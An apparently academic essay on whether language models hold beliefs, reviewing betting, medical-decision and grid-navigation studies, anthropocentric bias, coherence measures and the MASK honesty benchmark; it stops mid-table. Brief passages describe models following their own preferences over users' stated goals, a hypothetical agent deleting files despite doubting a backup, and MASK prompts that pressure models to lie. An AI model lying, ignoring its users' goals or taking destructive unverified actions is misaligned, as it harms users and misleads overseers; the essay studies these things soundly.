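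A model might bet the wrong amount only because it is bad at arithmetic, so Pal and colleagues also checked whether it picked the right side. No model did so more than 79% of the time under any condition, and some, including the GPT models, picked the wrong side more than half the time. Every model except Gemma 2 9B consistently picked the right side in a simpler task, where the bet was on a fair coin and the market put the chance of heads at 25% or 75%.

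The models' bets were much steadier than this suggests. The sides they picked under the two goals had a correlation of about 0.85 to 0.90, so random betting can't be the main problem. They may have been following another rule, such as betting on whichever outcome seemed more likely. With a credence of 30% and a market price of 20%, a model should bet on "yes", because the ticket is underpriced. A model that always backed the favourite would bet on "no". The coin test can't rule this out, since a fair coin has no favourite. The models may also have been pursuing different goals from the ones in the prompt. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models tend to fall back on their own preferences when a user specifies others.

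Pal and colleagues acknowledge that they may instead have measured confidence badly, but their measurements did predict a different kind of behaviour. When a user challenged an answer, most models were more likely to stick to it if they had been more confident in it at first. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that confidence and sticking always rise together, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and GPT-4o mini 0.88. These were the best overall scores, even though both models did badly at betting. This would be hard to explain if the models had no credences that affected what they did, and easier if their credences affected only some of their choices.

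### Decisions that reveal more than the stated probability

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, avoid assumptions about a model's preferences. They gave four models information about patients in four medical settings. In one conversation they asked for the probability that a patient had a condition, and in another they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision.

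They then ran two tests. The first checks whether the stated probability reflects all the model's information about the patient. If it does, the model's decision should give no further clue to whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 30% chance of illness and diagnoses half of them. If 40% of the patients it diagnosed turn out to be ill, compared with 20% of the others, its decisions reflected information that the 30% left out. The second test checks whether the model is more likely to diagnose illness when it states a higher probability. Both tests are necessary, because a system that named random numbers and made random decisions would pass the first.

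All 16 combinations of model and medical setting failed the first test, though the failures were mostly small for the stronger models. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 5% to 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of GPT-5, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. On the second test, nine combinations clearly passed, one clearly failed, and six were compatible with a flat relationship.

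A model can fail the first test even if the same belief guides what it says and what it does. If it expresses a single credence a little inaccurately in both its stated probability and its decision, the two together will predict illness better than the probability alone. Similarly, two slightly inaccurate thermometers give a better estimate of a room's temperature than either gives alone. Rounding can also cause a failure, as with a doctor who says "30%" for every risk between 25% and 35% but is more likely to treat the patients at the upper end. The result therefore fits with *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, where a single hidden credence predicted most of what the strongest models said and chose.

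Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the models' probabilities obeyed the rules of probability. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one, so a model's probabilities can guide its decisions without being coherent.

### What counts as action

In both studies, the "action" was more text. No money changed hands and no patient got a diagnosis, so a sceptic could say that they only compared two kinds of sentence. Speaking is also an action, and Miyazono and Bortolotti point out that patients who don't otherwise act on their delusions usually talk as if they believed them. Still, we want to know whether someone relies on a claim when they aren't being asked about it.

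A chatbot can pass or fail that version of the test. If it gives a high chance of rain and then plans a picnic in an open field for the same afternoon, it isn't relying on its forecast. But it may never receive any report of how the picnic went. Coding agents and other models that use tools are more like people in this respect, because their commands can change things outside the conversation and they receive the results. An agent that reports a backup as complete might then delete the original files. If the backup was incomplete, files are lost and the agent's next command may fail.

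Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied a simple agent of this kind. The model, gpt-oss-20b, had to navigate a small grid described in text, collect a key and unlock a door. In three of the failures they describe, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly said, when asked separately, that the way was blocked.

Across 3,194 moves, they used probes to estimate the model's belief about its position and used its moves to estimate the value it placed on each position. They then calculated how much value it lost by not making the best move available. The average loss fell from 0.467 when the model had to move at once to 0.268 when it could reason first. But the estimated values predicted only 29% of new moves without reasoning and 45% with it, compared with 25% for guessing among the four directions. Some of the apparent gap between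 belief and action may therefore come from errors in the estimated values.

The wall examples are harder to dismiss, but the question about the wall may have prompted the model to consider something it hadn't considered when it moved. Egan's friend, who tried to turn on a computer during a power cut, would also have answered correctly if someone had asked about the electricity. Asking at the time of the decision would reduce this problem. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) did this in a game with hidden information and found that a model's stated belief and its move could still disagree. It also reports that other researchers have found similar mismatches when models call tools.

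The backup could provide a clearer test. Researchers could ask an agent how likely it is that the backup is complete, then tell it to free some disk space, and vary how much harm a mistake would do. For holiday photographs the user has already printed, an agent that is 95% sure might reasonably delete the originals at once. For a company's only accounts, it should check the backup first, even if it is just as sure. If it checked more often when it was less sure or the files mattered more, its stated belief about the backup would be guiding its actions.

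## Whether people and models are judged by the same standard

Suppose an AI agent reports that the backup may be incomplete, then deletes the company's accounts without checking. Many people would conclude that the report didn't express a belief. If an office assistant did the same, the same people would call her careless but still assume she had beliefs about the backup. There may be good reasons to judge the two differently, but the deletion isn't one, because both of them did it.

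Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define anthropocentric bias as judging models by human standards without good reason, and refusing to accept that a real ability could differ from ours. One form is assuming that a model that fails a test must lack the ability, when something else may have caused the failure. Another is dismissing an ability because the model doesn't exercise it as people do. A model that had learned a general method for addition could add, even if no person had ever used that method, whereas a model that had only memorised a huge table of sums couldn't, because it would fail on any sum outside the table.

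Other minds can also be held to a standard that people don't meet. Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* for measuring other minds against an inflated picture of human performance. His main example is theory of mind, the ability to work out what others see, want and think. Chimpanzees have had some success in responding to what other chimpanzees can see when they are competing, but have mostly failed when cooperating. Daniel Povinelli and other sceptics reply that real theory of mind has to work across very different situations. But Povinelli concedes that people don't rely on such a general ability in most everyday dealings.

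The same mistake is easy to make about belief. Most of the people who missed the swapped photographs were sure they would have spotted such a trick. Someone equally confident might propose "recognises its own choices" as a test of belief and expect every person to pass.

Buckner takes his remedy from David Hume, who said that when people and animals share a mental operation, we should explain it in the same way for both. We should therefore be as sceptical about human results as about those of animals or models. Animals or models may still fail, since most people could meet a fair standard that nothing else meets. Buckner (2021) extends the argument to neural networks in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*. For example, he answers critics who call these networks black boxes by arguing that human decisions are opaque too, as the people who explained their choice of identical stockings showed.

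### When a failure can be excused

Cohen's defence of human reasoning relied on separating competence (what a system is able to do) from performance (what it does on one occasion under particular limits). A student who knows the material can fail an exam because of nerves, and one who doesn't can pass by cheating. Millière and Rathkopf point out that researchers allow for both kinds of mismatch in people. With models, researchers readily suspect that a success doesn't reflect competence, but seldom consider that a model might fail despite having it. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, likewise observe that people who reason badly are judged much more leniently, since hardly anyone infers that they can't think.

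Excusing a failed test is justified only when there is evidence of an obstacle, because excuses need limits here, as they do for delusions. Millière and Buckner (2024) add in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that psychologists rarely provide such evidence even for people.

One good way to show that a failure doesn't reflect a lack of ability is to remove the obstacle. A student who fails a sum in her head but gets it right with pen and paper could do the sum all along. Millière and Rathkopf describe a comparable result from an experimental model called Huginn, which can process a sentence for more or fewer steps before answering. In one sentence, somebody making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few steps, the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big. With more steps, it switched to the correct answer,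 "glow sticks".

Having to answer a question can also lower a model's score. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested models' sensitivity to grammar in two ways. They asked each model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" was better, and they also compared the probabilities it gave to the two sentences. Models often did better when probabilities were compared, presumably because they didn't have to judge the grammar and report that judgment. But reading probabilities directly doesn't always favour the model, and it made the Qwen model in *Beyond Calibration* look less coherent.

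People can also disagree about whether a difficulty in a test is an obstacle to showing the ability or part of the ability itself. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that models did well on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse. They took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the shuffled version requires counting along the new alphabet, which models do badly without a tool.

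The same dispute can arise over belief. Suppose a model believes that a backup is incomplete but misjudges what "33.3%" means in an instruction. Its trouble with percentages keeps it from showing the belief, and we can fix that by rewording the instruction. But if the model never uses the information about the backup in any inference, there is a much weaker case for excusing its failure. On most accounts, believing something partly consists in using it to draw inferences, so a model that couldn't do this would lack part of what the test is meant to detect.

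### Nested sentences

*Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes how unequal conditions distorted a comparison of people and models on nested grammar. Yair Lakretz and colleagues used sentences with one clause inside another, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are…". The respondent has to know that "holds" goes with "man", despite the other nouns nearby. GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019, was nearly perfect on short versions. When the researchers added a three-word phrase such as "near the cabinet", it did worse than chance at choosing between "hold" and "holds". The researchers concluded that models of this type were fundamentally limited in handling such sentences.

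In an earlier study, people received instructions, examples and feedback, while the language model saw only the test sentences. In 2023 Andrew Lampinen gave a later model, Chinchilla, several example sentences before each test sentence, and it did better than the people had, even on the hardest sentences. He also reexamined the human results and found that, even after their training, people seemed close to guessing the first few times they met a difficult structure.

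Chinchilla's larger size might account for some of its improvement over GPT-2-XL, but GPT-3 was also larger than GPT-2-XL and still failed without examples. The examples may have partly taught Chinchilla the grammar instead of showing it what the task was. But the people's training could have taught them in the same way, so this is no reason to allow training for one and not the other.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

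Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, proposes three ways to make such comparisons fairer, with examples from image recognition.

Researchers can give a machine the same limits as people. Tiny changes to a picture of a cat can make a machine label it a dog, though people see no difference. People may miss the changes because their eyes are too weak to register them, not because they process images in a deeply different way. When researchers passed pictures through a model of the retina before the machine labeled them, the changes needed to make it label a cat a dog also made the cat look like a dog to people, at least at a glance.

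Researchers can test people under the same limits as a machine. Some machines confidently label certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels that doesn't include "black and white bars". When people had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict.

Researchers can also adapt the task to each kind of subject. To study how subjects learn from rewards, psychologists give rats water and adults money, because money wouldn't work as a reward for rats. In one study of vision, people's accuracy at recognising objects from small patches of a picture dropped sharply once the patches shrank past a certain size, while machines' accuracy declined gradually. But the researchers had chosen the patches to suit people. With patches chosen to suit machines, the machines' accuracy also dropped sharply.

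A difference that remains after unfair test conditions are removed is probably real. Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee raised among people, was taught sign language, so chimpanzees' inability to produce human speech sounds couldn't explain a failure. He picked up some signs but never the grammar. Nine image-recognition networks trained on pairs of shapes remained at or near chance in judging whether two shapes were the same, and Firestone found no unfair condition that explained this.

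Several of the belief studies would need changes to meet these conditions:

| Condition | How it can differ | How to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Lakretz's human subjects knew what the task was, and the models had to infer it | Give both the same explanation, including what form the answer should take |
| Practice | People had examples and feedback | Give both the same number of examples |
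| Memory aids | Wu's models could reread their earlier answers, and the people couldn't | Leave the record in view for both, or remove it for both |
| Time | Some models must answer at once, while people can stop to think | Let both work through the steps in writing, or neither |
| Attempts | Jev faced the Linda problem 500 times, and each student faced it once | Compare the spread of answers from many people with the spread from many conversations, and never pick out the best |

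Whether people and models can each work out intermediate steps matters more than whether they get the same number of seconds, since a model can write a page in the time a person takes to read the question. Van Dijk and colleagues recommend asking a model the same question repeatedly, and in different words, because a single output is a poor guide to what it can do. The questions should also be new to both people and models. Otherwise the model may be repeating a memorized answer, as the altered chameleon puzzles suggested.

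### Why the same failure may count for more against a model

Even under identical conditions, a failure needn't mean the same thing for people and models, because we have evidence besides tests that people have beliefs. Someone who says that a shop shuts at six usually acts on it too, and people do this thousands of times in their lives, about things no psychologist asks them. Babies stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, so they seem to expect things to fall long before they could repeat what adults say about gravity. Anyone who is sure they have beliefs also has good reason to think that others with the same kind of brain and upbringing have them.

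Tests designed for people rely on earlier evidence about people. Millière and Buckner point out that psychologists had independent grounds for thinking that people have theory of mind, such as its early appearance in children and its partial separation from general intelligence. A story that tests for theory of mind in a child therefore measures something psychologists already had reason to think was there, but researchers lack those grounds when they give the same story to a model.

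A model's answers might also be copied from what people have written, which is usually not true of a person's answers. Its training text includes both people's mistakes and the textbooks that correct them. If students get the Linda question wrong because they judge her by resemblance, their error doesn't cast doubt on their beliefs about her. A model might give the same answer only because it is common in the training text, and then that excuse wouldn't apply. A correct answer might be copied too.

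Developers can also train a model to do well on a particular test, deliberately or by accident. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that GPT-4's training data included solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming contest, and that it did much worse on problems it hadn't seen. They also describe how competition for the best scores leads developers to optimise for the test instead of the ability it is meant to measure. People can cram for exams, but no one has studied every published psychology experiment.

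Finally, one success tells us more about a person's other abilities than about a model's. According to Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that someone who can do one intellectually demanding thing can probably do many others, but that this inference doesn't work for machines. For example, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Large Language Models* that models have correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to apply it, in ways that no person who could define it would.

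### The same evidence with different starting points

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a failure on some test is five times as likely if the subject has no belief about the matter as it is if the subject has one. By Bayes' rule, the failure divides the odds of belief by five:

| | Probability of belief before | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 19.8 to 1 | about 0.95 |
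| Model | 0.30 | 0.43 to 1 | 0.086 to 1 | about 0.08 |

A researcher who started with those figures could give little weight to the person's failure and a lot to the model's without applying a double standard. This is the best answer to cruder uses of the parity argument, which simply point out that people fail too.

But failure can be five times as likely without belief only if believers fail at most 20% of the time, because a subject without beliefs can't fail more than 100% of the time. In the Linda experiments, about 85% of people failed. If believing models would fail as often, the factor could be no more than 1 / 0.85, or about 1.18, and one failure would lower the probability that the model has beliefs only from 0.30 to about 0.27. A believer built like a model might not share the human habit of judging by resemblance, and so might fail less often, but a sceptic who argues this has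 to estimate the failure rate for a kind of believer that nobody has identified.

The researcher also needs to defend the 0.30. If she chose it because models do badly on tests of belief, she would be counting those failures twice. If she chose it because models are so unlike people, it might just be another form of anthropocentric bias. Shared biology is good evidence that other people have beliefs, but its absence is weaker evidence that a model has none, just as a family resemblance is better evidence that two men are brothers than the lack of one is that they aren't. How much biology should count also depends on what belief is. An interpretivist will care about neurons only as far as they help to predict behaviour.

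The evidence from action is different, because a model can acquire it. If an agent kept checking backups when it was unsure, across many kinds of work, a researcher would have reason to raise the 0.30 before the next test. Buckner recommends being as sceptical about people as about models. To do that, the researcher should ask how much of the 0.99 comes from this kind of evidence and then look for the same kind in the model.

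She could also report the factor and let her readers choose their own starting figure. Someone who began at 0.70 would end at about 0.32 after the same failure, and someone who began at 0.30 would end at 0.08. They could agree on how strong the experiment's evidence was even though they still disagreed about the model.

### Which thing has the belief?

Any such probability has to be about a particular believer. A person is easy to identify as the same believer from one day to the next, because she has the same body and usually remembers what she said. With a language model, the believer might be the weights, which are used in millions of conversations at once. It might be a single conversation, which has its own history and ends when the user leaves. Or it might be a persona that the model is prompted to play, such as a weather forecaster.

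Suppose a model puts the chance of rain at 60% in one conversation and 50% in another. If the weights are the believer, the model has contradicted itself. If each conversation has its own believer, as Goldstein suggested, then two believers disagree, as two people might, and neither is incoherent for that reason. If the beliefs belong to personas, there is a contradiction only if both prompts elicited the same persona.

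The choice also affects how many subjects an experiment has. Jev got the edited Linda problem wrong in every run. If each run is a subject, every subject made the same mistake, which would be more uniform than any human sample. If the weights are the subject, there was only one, and a better comparison would be one person who kept forgetting the question and answering it again.

Van Duijn and colleagues describe a further choice, which is whether to judge the bare model or the larger system around it. Software can give a model a file of notes, which it consults as a forgetful person consults a notebook. Some philosophers count a notebook as part of its owner's mind if the owner relies on it in the right way. On that view, a system might believe that a meeting is on Friday because that date is in its notes, even though the bare model has no record of it.

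A defender of belief in models could choose what counts as the believer after seeing the results. If answers conflict between conversations, he could say that each conversation is a separate believer. If they conflict within one conversation, he could say that the believer is the weights, which give the right answer most of the time. No result would then count against his view. A critic could likewise pick whichever unit looked worst. Researchers should therefore name the believer before they run the test.

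The best choice may depend on the belief. The weights are the natural candidate for "Paris is in France", which a model says in nearly every conversation, but a poor one for "the user's flight leaves at nine", which the model learned a minute ago. Many cases are probably mixed, as Smolin and Wilder's experiment with repeated reasoning suggests.

### Seeing beliefs that are not there

Anthropomorphism is the opposite error, in which people attribute human qualities to something without enough evidence. People are more prone to it with language models than with animals, because the models have learned from text in which people write "I think" and "I'm fairly sure", and will produce those words whether or not they have any beliefs. Van Duijn and colleagues say the habit is deeply ingrained among researchers as well as the public.

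The habit also affects how people read test results. Michal Kosinski gave GPT-3 stories in which a character has a false belief, and it did about as well as nine-year-old children. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the stories that should not have troubled a person who understood false beliefs, and the models did much worse. Van Duijn and colleagues describe another study, in which models trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan predicted the next turn almost perfectly but failed when the route included unusual but legal detours. The map that researchers reconstructed from the models' predictions was full of impossible streets, though people would naturally have taken the near-perfect predictions as a sign that the models had a map of the city.

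Looking inside a model doesn't remove the danger. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing wooden letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond wouldn't represent it. Someone who already thinks of a model as a believer may likewise be too quick to treat whatever a probe decodes as a belief.

A weak human result can also make a model look better than it is. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, discusses a comparison of ChatGPT's answers to 195 medical questions with those doctors had given on Reddit. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, compared with 22% of the doctors'. Doctors may put less effort into answering strangers online than they would for a patient. The human failures in belief experiments deserve the same scrutiny, especially those of Wu's paid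 workers, who had little reason to read closely.

Excusing a model's failures can also be anthropomorphic. Blaming every failure on an awkward prompt while accepting every success at face value would be the sceptics' double standard in reverse. A model that succeeds only after many hints may have got the answer from the hints. To check, researchers could give the same hints to a simpler system that they are confident lacks the ability. If that system also succeeds, the success came from the hints rather than the ability.

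Animal researchers have a rule against anthropomorphism, which the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed more than a century ago. Under this rule, they should not explain an action by a higher mental process if they can fairly explain it by a lower one. Some read it as an instruction to assume the lower explanation is true. Buckner prefers a weaker reading, that researchers should stay undecided when they can't rule out either explanation. Curry, in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief*, also thinks that people have often misread Morgan as condemning mental explanations altogether. On the weaker reading, if a model could have memorised the original Linda problem, its correct answer is no evidence either way, and the researcher needs a new problem.

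Researchers may not all need to be neutral. *Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy* argues that the study of animal minds gains from competition between researchers who lean towards mental explanations and those who lean against them. This seems right for language models too, provided both sides test their views on the same evidence. Hertwig and Kahneman did this with the Linda problem, even though they disagreed about the result. A sceptic and a defender of belief in models could likewise agree on the instructions, the number of attempts, and who or what is supposed to hold the belief before either saw an answer.

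## How strict a fair test of belief should be

A sceptic and a defender might agree on the questions, the number of attempts and who holds the belief, but still disagree about how well a believer has to do. Most people think a believer can fall short of perfect coherence, but wouldn't credit beliefs to something that constantly contradicted itself. To choose a pass mark between these extremes, the two sides first need a way to measure how incoherent a set of credences is.

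### Measuring incoherence by degree

De Finetti's result about sure losses only sorts credences into coherent and incoherent. In *Measures of incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) used the size of the loss to measure how incoherent credences are. The person with a credence of 0.7 that it will rain and 0.5 that it won't would pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and 50 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. If she buys both, she loses 20 cents whatever the weather, because exactly one ticket pays out. Buying two of each would double her loss without making her credences more incoherent, so Schervish and colleagues divide the loss by the size of the bets. They consider several ways of doing this. Dividing by the combined payout of both tickets gives 0.2 / 2 = 0.1, and dividing by the largest single payout gives 0.2 / 1 = 0.2.

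Another approach is to measure how far the credences are from the nearest coherent ones. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) describes measures of this kind, which equal zero only when the credences are coherent. The nearest coherent pair to her credences of 0.7 and 0.5 is 0.6 and 0.4, at a distance of √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. The worst possible pairs, 1 and 1 or 0 and 0, are about 0.71 from the nearest coherent pair, so her credences about rain are about a fifth as incoherent as they could be.

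The answer depends partly on the choice of measure. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) uses both squared distance and generalized Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory. In this example, the second measure shrinks both credences in the same proportion, so the nearest coherent pair is about 0.58 and 0.42. The distance and the loss rate can also rank people differently. If she had the same two credences about wind as well, her distance from coherence would rise to 0.2, but her loss rate would still be 0.1, because she would lose 40 cents on four tickets. The loss rate therefore doesn't show how widespread her incoherence is. The distance can grow just from asking more questions, so a researcher comparing a person's 50 answers with a model's 8,000 would need some kind of average.

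Measuring how close someone is to being coherent is also only useful if being closer is better. The philosopher Julia Staffel argues that it is, as Konek explains in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*. Joyce's result already implies that the woman would be more accurate at 0.6 and 0.4. Staffel adds that every step toward those numbers improves her accuracy and shrinks her guaranteed loss, even if she never reaches them.

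Konek agrees that approaching coherence can help, but points out that the nearest coherent credences may be the wrong ones. In his example, Joshua knows that a coin lands heads 20% of the time. He has a credence of 0.2 in heads and, incoherently, 0.2 in tails. The nearest coherent pair is 0.5 and 0.5, although what he knows supports 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose he has to choose between two bets, and uses his credence in heads to decide:

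| Bet | Heads | Tails | Average value if heads has a 20% chance | Average value if heads has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3 | 4 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Risky | −1 | 6 | 4.6 | 2.5 |

With a credence of 0.2, the bettor takes the risky bet, which is the better one for this coin. Moving to 0.5 would make him coherent but lead him to take the wrong bet. Konek adds that conspiracy theorists can be perfectly coherent too.

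A coherence score by itself is a poor measure of belief. Software could replace each pair of a chatbot's answers with the nearest coherent pair, which would reduce the chatbot's incoherence on those questions to zero. The underlying model would be unchanged, so we would have no more reason to say that it had beliefs.

### Four cases

A good standard should give sensible verdicts on cases that are already fairly clear. Here are four invented ones:

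- a typical adult, who gets the Linda problem wrong and gives odds that don't quite add up
- a four-year-old, who drags a chair to the cupboard where the biscuits are but can't say how likely anything is
- a man with advanced memory loss, who says that his wife is at work and a minute later that she died, but who blows on his tea when it is hot
- a language model whose answers about the weather fit together almost perfectly, but whose answers about medicine change with every rewording

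Most people would say that the adult and the child have plenty of beliefs. They would probably say that the man believes his tea is hot, and hesitate over what he believes about his wife. Six possible standards would treat the four like this:

| Standard | Adult | Child | Man with memory loss | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect coherence | No beliefs | No beliefs | No beliefs | No beliefs |
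| As good as a typical adult on matched tests | Has beliefs | No beliefs | No beliefs | Depends on the mix of questions |
| Belief predicts better than other descriptions | Has beliefs | Has beliefs | Borderline | Depends on the mix of questions |
| A profile of scores with no pass mark | High on most | High for actions, low for answers | Low, except for actions on what he can see | High on weather, low on medicine |
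| Topic by topic | Beliefs on most topics | Beliefs about familiar things | A belief about the tea, perhaps none about his wife | Beliefs about weather, none about medicine |
| Steady enough for the purpose (here, taking its word) | Usually | Sometimes | Rarely | On weather only |

Cherniak argued that no finite creature could be perfectly coherent, and that is a good enough reason not to require perfect coherence in a test of belief. Requiring it would avoid having to defend a cut-off, and Dennett had complained that any line short of perfection was arbitrary. Perfect coherence is still useful as the zero point of the scales above.

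Interpretivists count a system as coherent enough to have beliefs if attributing beliefs to it is the best way to predict what it does. Researchers could test this by comparing how well two rules predict a model's answers to new questions. One rule might assign the model a single credence about each patient, and the other might be that it answers "yes" whenever the question mentions a symptom. If the first rule correctly predicted 62 of 100 new answers and the second 81, attributing beliefs to the model wouldn't be the best way to predict its answers about medicine. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* came close to this test, but mostly compared a simple account of belief with more elaborate ones and didn't try a rule about wording.

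This standard gives the right result for the child, since what she does with the chair makes sense once we know where she thinks the biscuits are. Its weakness is that the result depends on which other descriptions we compare with descriptions in terms of belief. Anyone with a model's weights and the text of the conversation could calculate the probability of every answer, and no description in terms of belief could predict the answers better. A complete simulation of someone's brain might do the same for a person. The comparison therefore has to be limited to descriptions that are about as short and easy to use as talk of belief, and people may disagree about which those are.

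The result for the uneven model also depends on how many questions are about the weather. Judging each topic separately removes that problem, and Converse already did this with people's political opinions.

Consistency within a topic is too easy to achieve if the topic is very narrow. If "the closing time of this shop" counts as a topic, a phrasebook that contains the sentence "The shop shuts at six" is consistent about it. A topic therefore has to be broad enough for beliefs within it to combine, as a forecast of rain combines with a plan for a picnic. Even then, some beliefs depend on others from outside the topic, as Mrs T's belief about McKinley depended on knowing what death is. Researchers should name both the believer and the topics before they see the answers.

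A profile of scores keeps all this detail. Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria come in degrees, so a researcher could report how coherent the model is on weather and on medicine, and how much its representations of each topic guide what it does, without ruling on whether it has beliefs. This suits in-between beliefs, such as the man's about his wife. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the possibility that there is no fact about how our existing concepts of mind apply to language models, in which case it might be better to design new ones. Profiles should appeal to anyone who holds that view. But researchers could draw up a profile even for a coin, which has no beliefs, and they would still have to decide whether, for example, consistency under rewording matters more than guiding action. Some questions also need a yes or a no, such as whether a chatbot has just lied.

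Applying the test of prediction one topic at a time seems to be the most sensible way to decide whether a system has beliefs. The results match ordinary judgments about the adult, the child and the tea, and the test explains why the man's wife is a hard case.

### Human scores as a pass mark

Many people will still prefer to compare models with a typical adult. A model then couldn't fail for mistakes that most people make, and researchers would have a number to aim for, though they would find it hard to choose that number.

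If "typical" means the median, half of all adults score below it, and requiring a typical score on every test would exclude even more. Even if the pass mark were low enough for 80% of adults to reach it on each of eight tests, only about 17% (0.8⁸) would pass all eight if the results were independent. In practice the scores would be related, so more adults would pass, but many would still fail at least one test, and the child would fail nearly every test that involved a number.

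To avoid this, researchers could set the pass mark at the lowest human score. But 85% of the students got the Linda problem wrong by choosing "feminist bank teller", so a system could pass by getting it wrong every time. A coin weighted to land on that answer 85% of the time would match the students' error rate.

A pass mark based on people's scores also depends on which people the researcher recruits. It would be very easy to reach if it were based on Wu's inattentive paid workers, while most of the public would miss a mark based on professional forecasters, at least on questions about probability. It is hard to see why this choice should decide whether a model has beliefs.

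The case that people have beliefs never depended on test scores. If people score low on a test, that shows believers can get low scores, but it doesn't show that everything with a low score is a believer. A fluent French speaker with a blocked ear might get half the words in a dictation right, but so might someone who knows no French and copies from a neighbour.

One test covers very little of a system's behaviour, and knowing the cause of a score helps us predict the rest. The cause is therefore useful evidence even if, as an interpretivist could argue, causes don't matter when the behaviour is the same. A student who judges Linda by her resemblance to a feminist will probably make the same mistake about a man called Bill, and will often get the problem right when the researcher asks about numbers of people out of 100. A model that has copied a common wrong answer may do neither. Equal scores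 are good evidence that the student and the model have similar beliefs only if the scores would stay equal when the questions changed.

Researchers could therefore compare where people and models make mistakes and what makes those mistakes go away. This comparison is a much better test of whether a model is like us, but a believer unlike us would fail it. Stich, who tied belief to similarity to us, might accept this result, but Dennett wouldn't.

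Human scores still limit how strict other standards can be. Under the parity argument, a proposed requirement for having beliefs is too strict if it would exclude most adults, or all four-year-olds.

### Animals

A dog can't answer any question about Linda, so anyone who thinks belief requires human-level scores on verbal tests must either deny that dogs have beliefs or say that the tests don't apply to dogs. The second is much more plausible, because being unable to take a test is different from scoring badly on it. Researchers could test a dog's coherence through its choices instead. A dog that preferred the first of three bowls to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first would be inconsistent in a way that people sometimes are, but hardly anyone would conclude that it had no beliefs about its food.

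Prediction works better for animals, as Dennett's mouse suggests, although Goldstein and Levinstein note that philosophers disagree about whether we need beliefs to predict what animals do. Habit, the main alternative to belief, is enough to explain why a dog runs to the door whenever it hears its lead. But if the dog watches its owner put the lead in the car and then, for the first time, waits by the car, a belief about where the lead is begins to look like the better explanation.

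If belief is judged topic by topic, the dog might have beliefs about walks and food but none about politics. Its profile would have high scores for action and blanks for speech. A chatbot without tools would have nearly the reverse, because it gives many answers and takes hardly any actions. Averaging the two kinds of evidence would therefore be misleading about both the dog and the chatbot. A customs officer who works with a sniffer dog needs it to be consistent about drugs, even if it is confused about other things.

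### Beliefs steady enough to rely on

A system can have beliefs that nobody should rely on. The man with memory loss may really believe, for a minute, that his wife is at work, but a nurse who wants to know whom to call can't rely on what he says.

The purpose of asking makes a poor definition of belief, because the man doesn't gain or lose a belief when the nurse picks up the phone. But it is reasonable to look for more or less steadiness, depending on the purpose, before acting on what someone seems to believe. Herrmann and Levinstein partly build this into their criteria, which they chose to be useful to people who have to interpret models. They imagine language models that interview job candidates, recommend some of them and give reasons. An employer would want to know whether the model had relied on those reasons or on something like the candidate's race, and a belief that nobody could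 measure wouldn't help with that.

Lie detection needs an especially steady belief, because the researcher has to compare that belief with a statement. *The MASK Benchmark* defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes, made to get someone to accept it. For each claim, the researchers use a prompt that pressures the model to say something false, such as a request for a press statement. They also ask about the claim neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no claims they add two indirect questions. If the model gives no definite answer or its answers conflict, they record "no belief", and whatever it says under pressure about that claim doesn't count as a lie.

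Requiring all five answers to agree can be a severe test. A model that has a view on a claim and expresses it correctly nine times in ten would pass only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and the researchers would record "no belief" the other 41%. The rule would undercount the model's beliefs, but it is a reasonable way to avoid false accusations. A prosecutor in a perjury trial also has to show what the witness believed, but can use her letters, actions and motives as evidence. The MASK researchers have only the model's answers, so they have good reason to want those answers to be steadier than anyone expects from people in ordinary conversation.

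Researchers who use UK AISI's *MASK*, the UK AI Security Institute's version of the benchmark, can choose how strict to be by setting how many times to ask about each belief and how close two numbers must be to count as a match. One category of MASK has no belief questions. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that the prompt in this category gives the model the facts in private and encourages it to tell the user something else. If a press officer had just read an internal memo, we would normally assume that she believed it. That assumption is a little riskier for a model, which might be treating the memo as part of a story, though the MASK researchers avoided obviously fictional settings for that reason.

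The "no belief" rule also affects the scores. MASK's honesty score is the share of all claims on which a model doesn't lie, so a claim on which it has no identifiable belief counts in its favour. With invented figures for two models:

| | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Claims tested | 100 | 100 |
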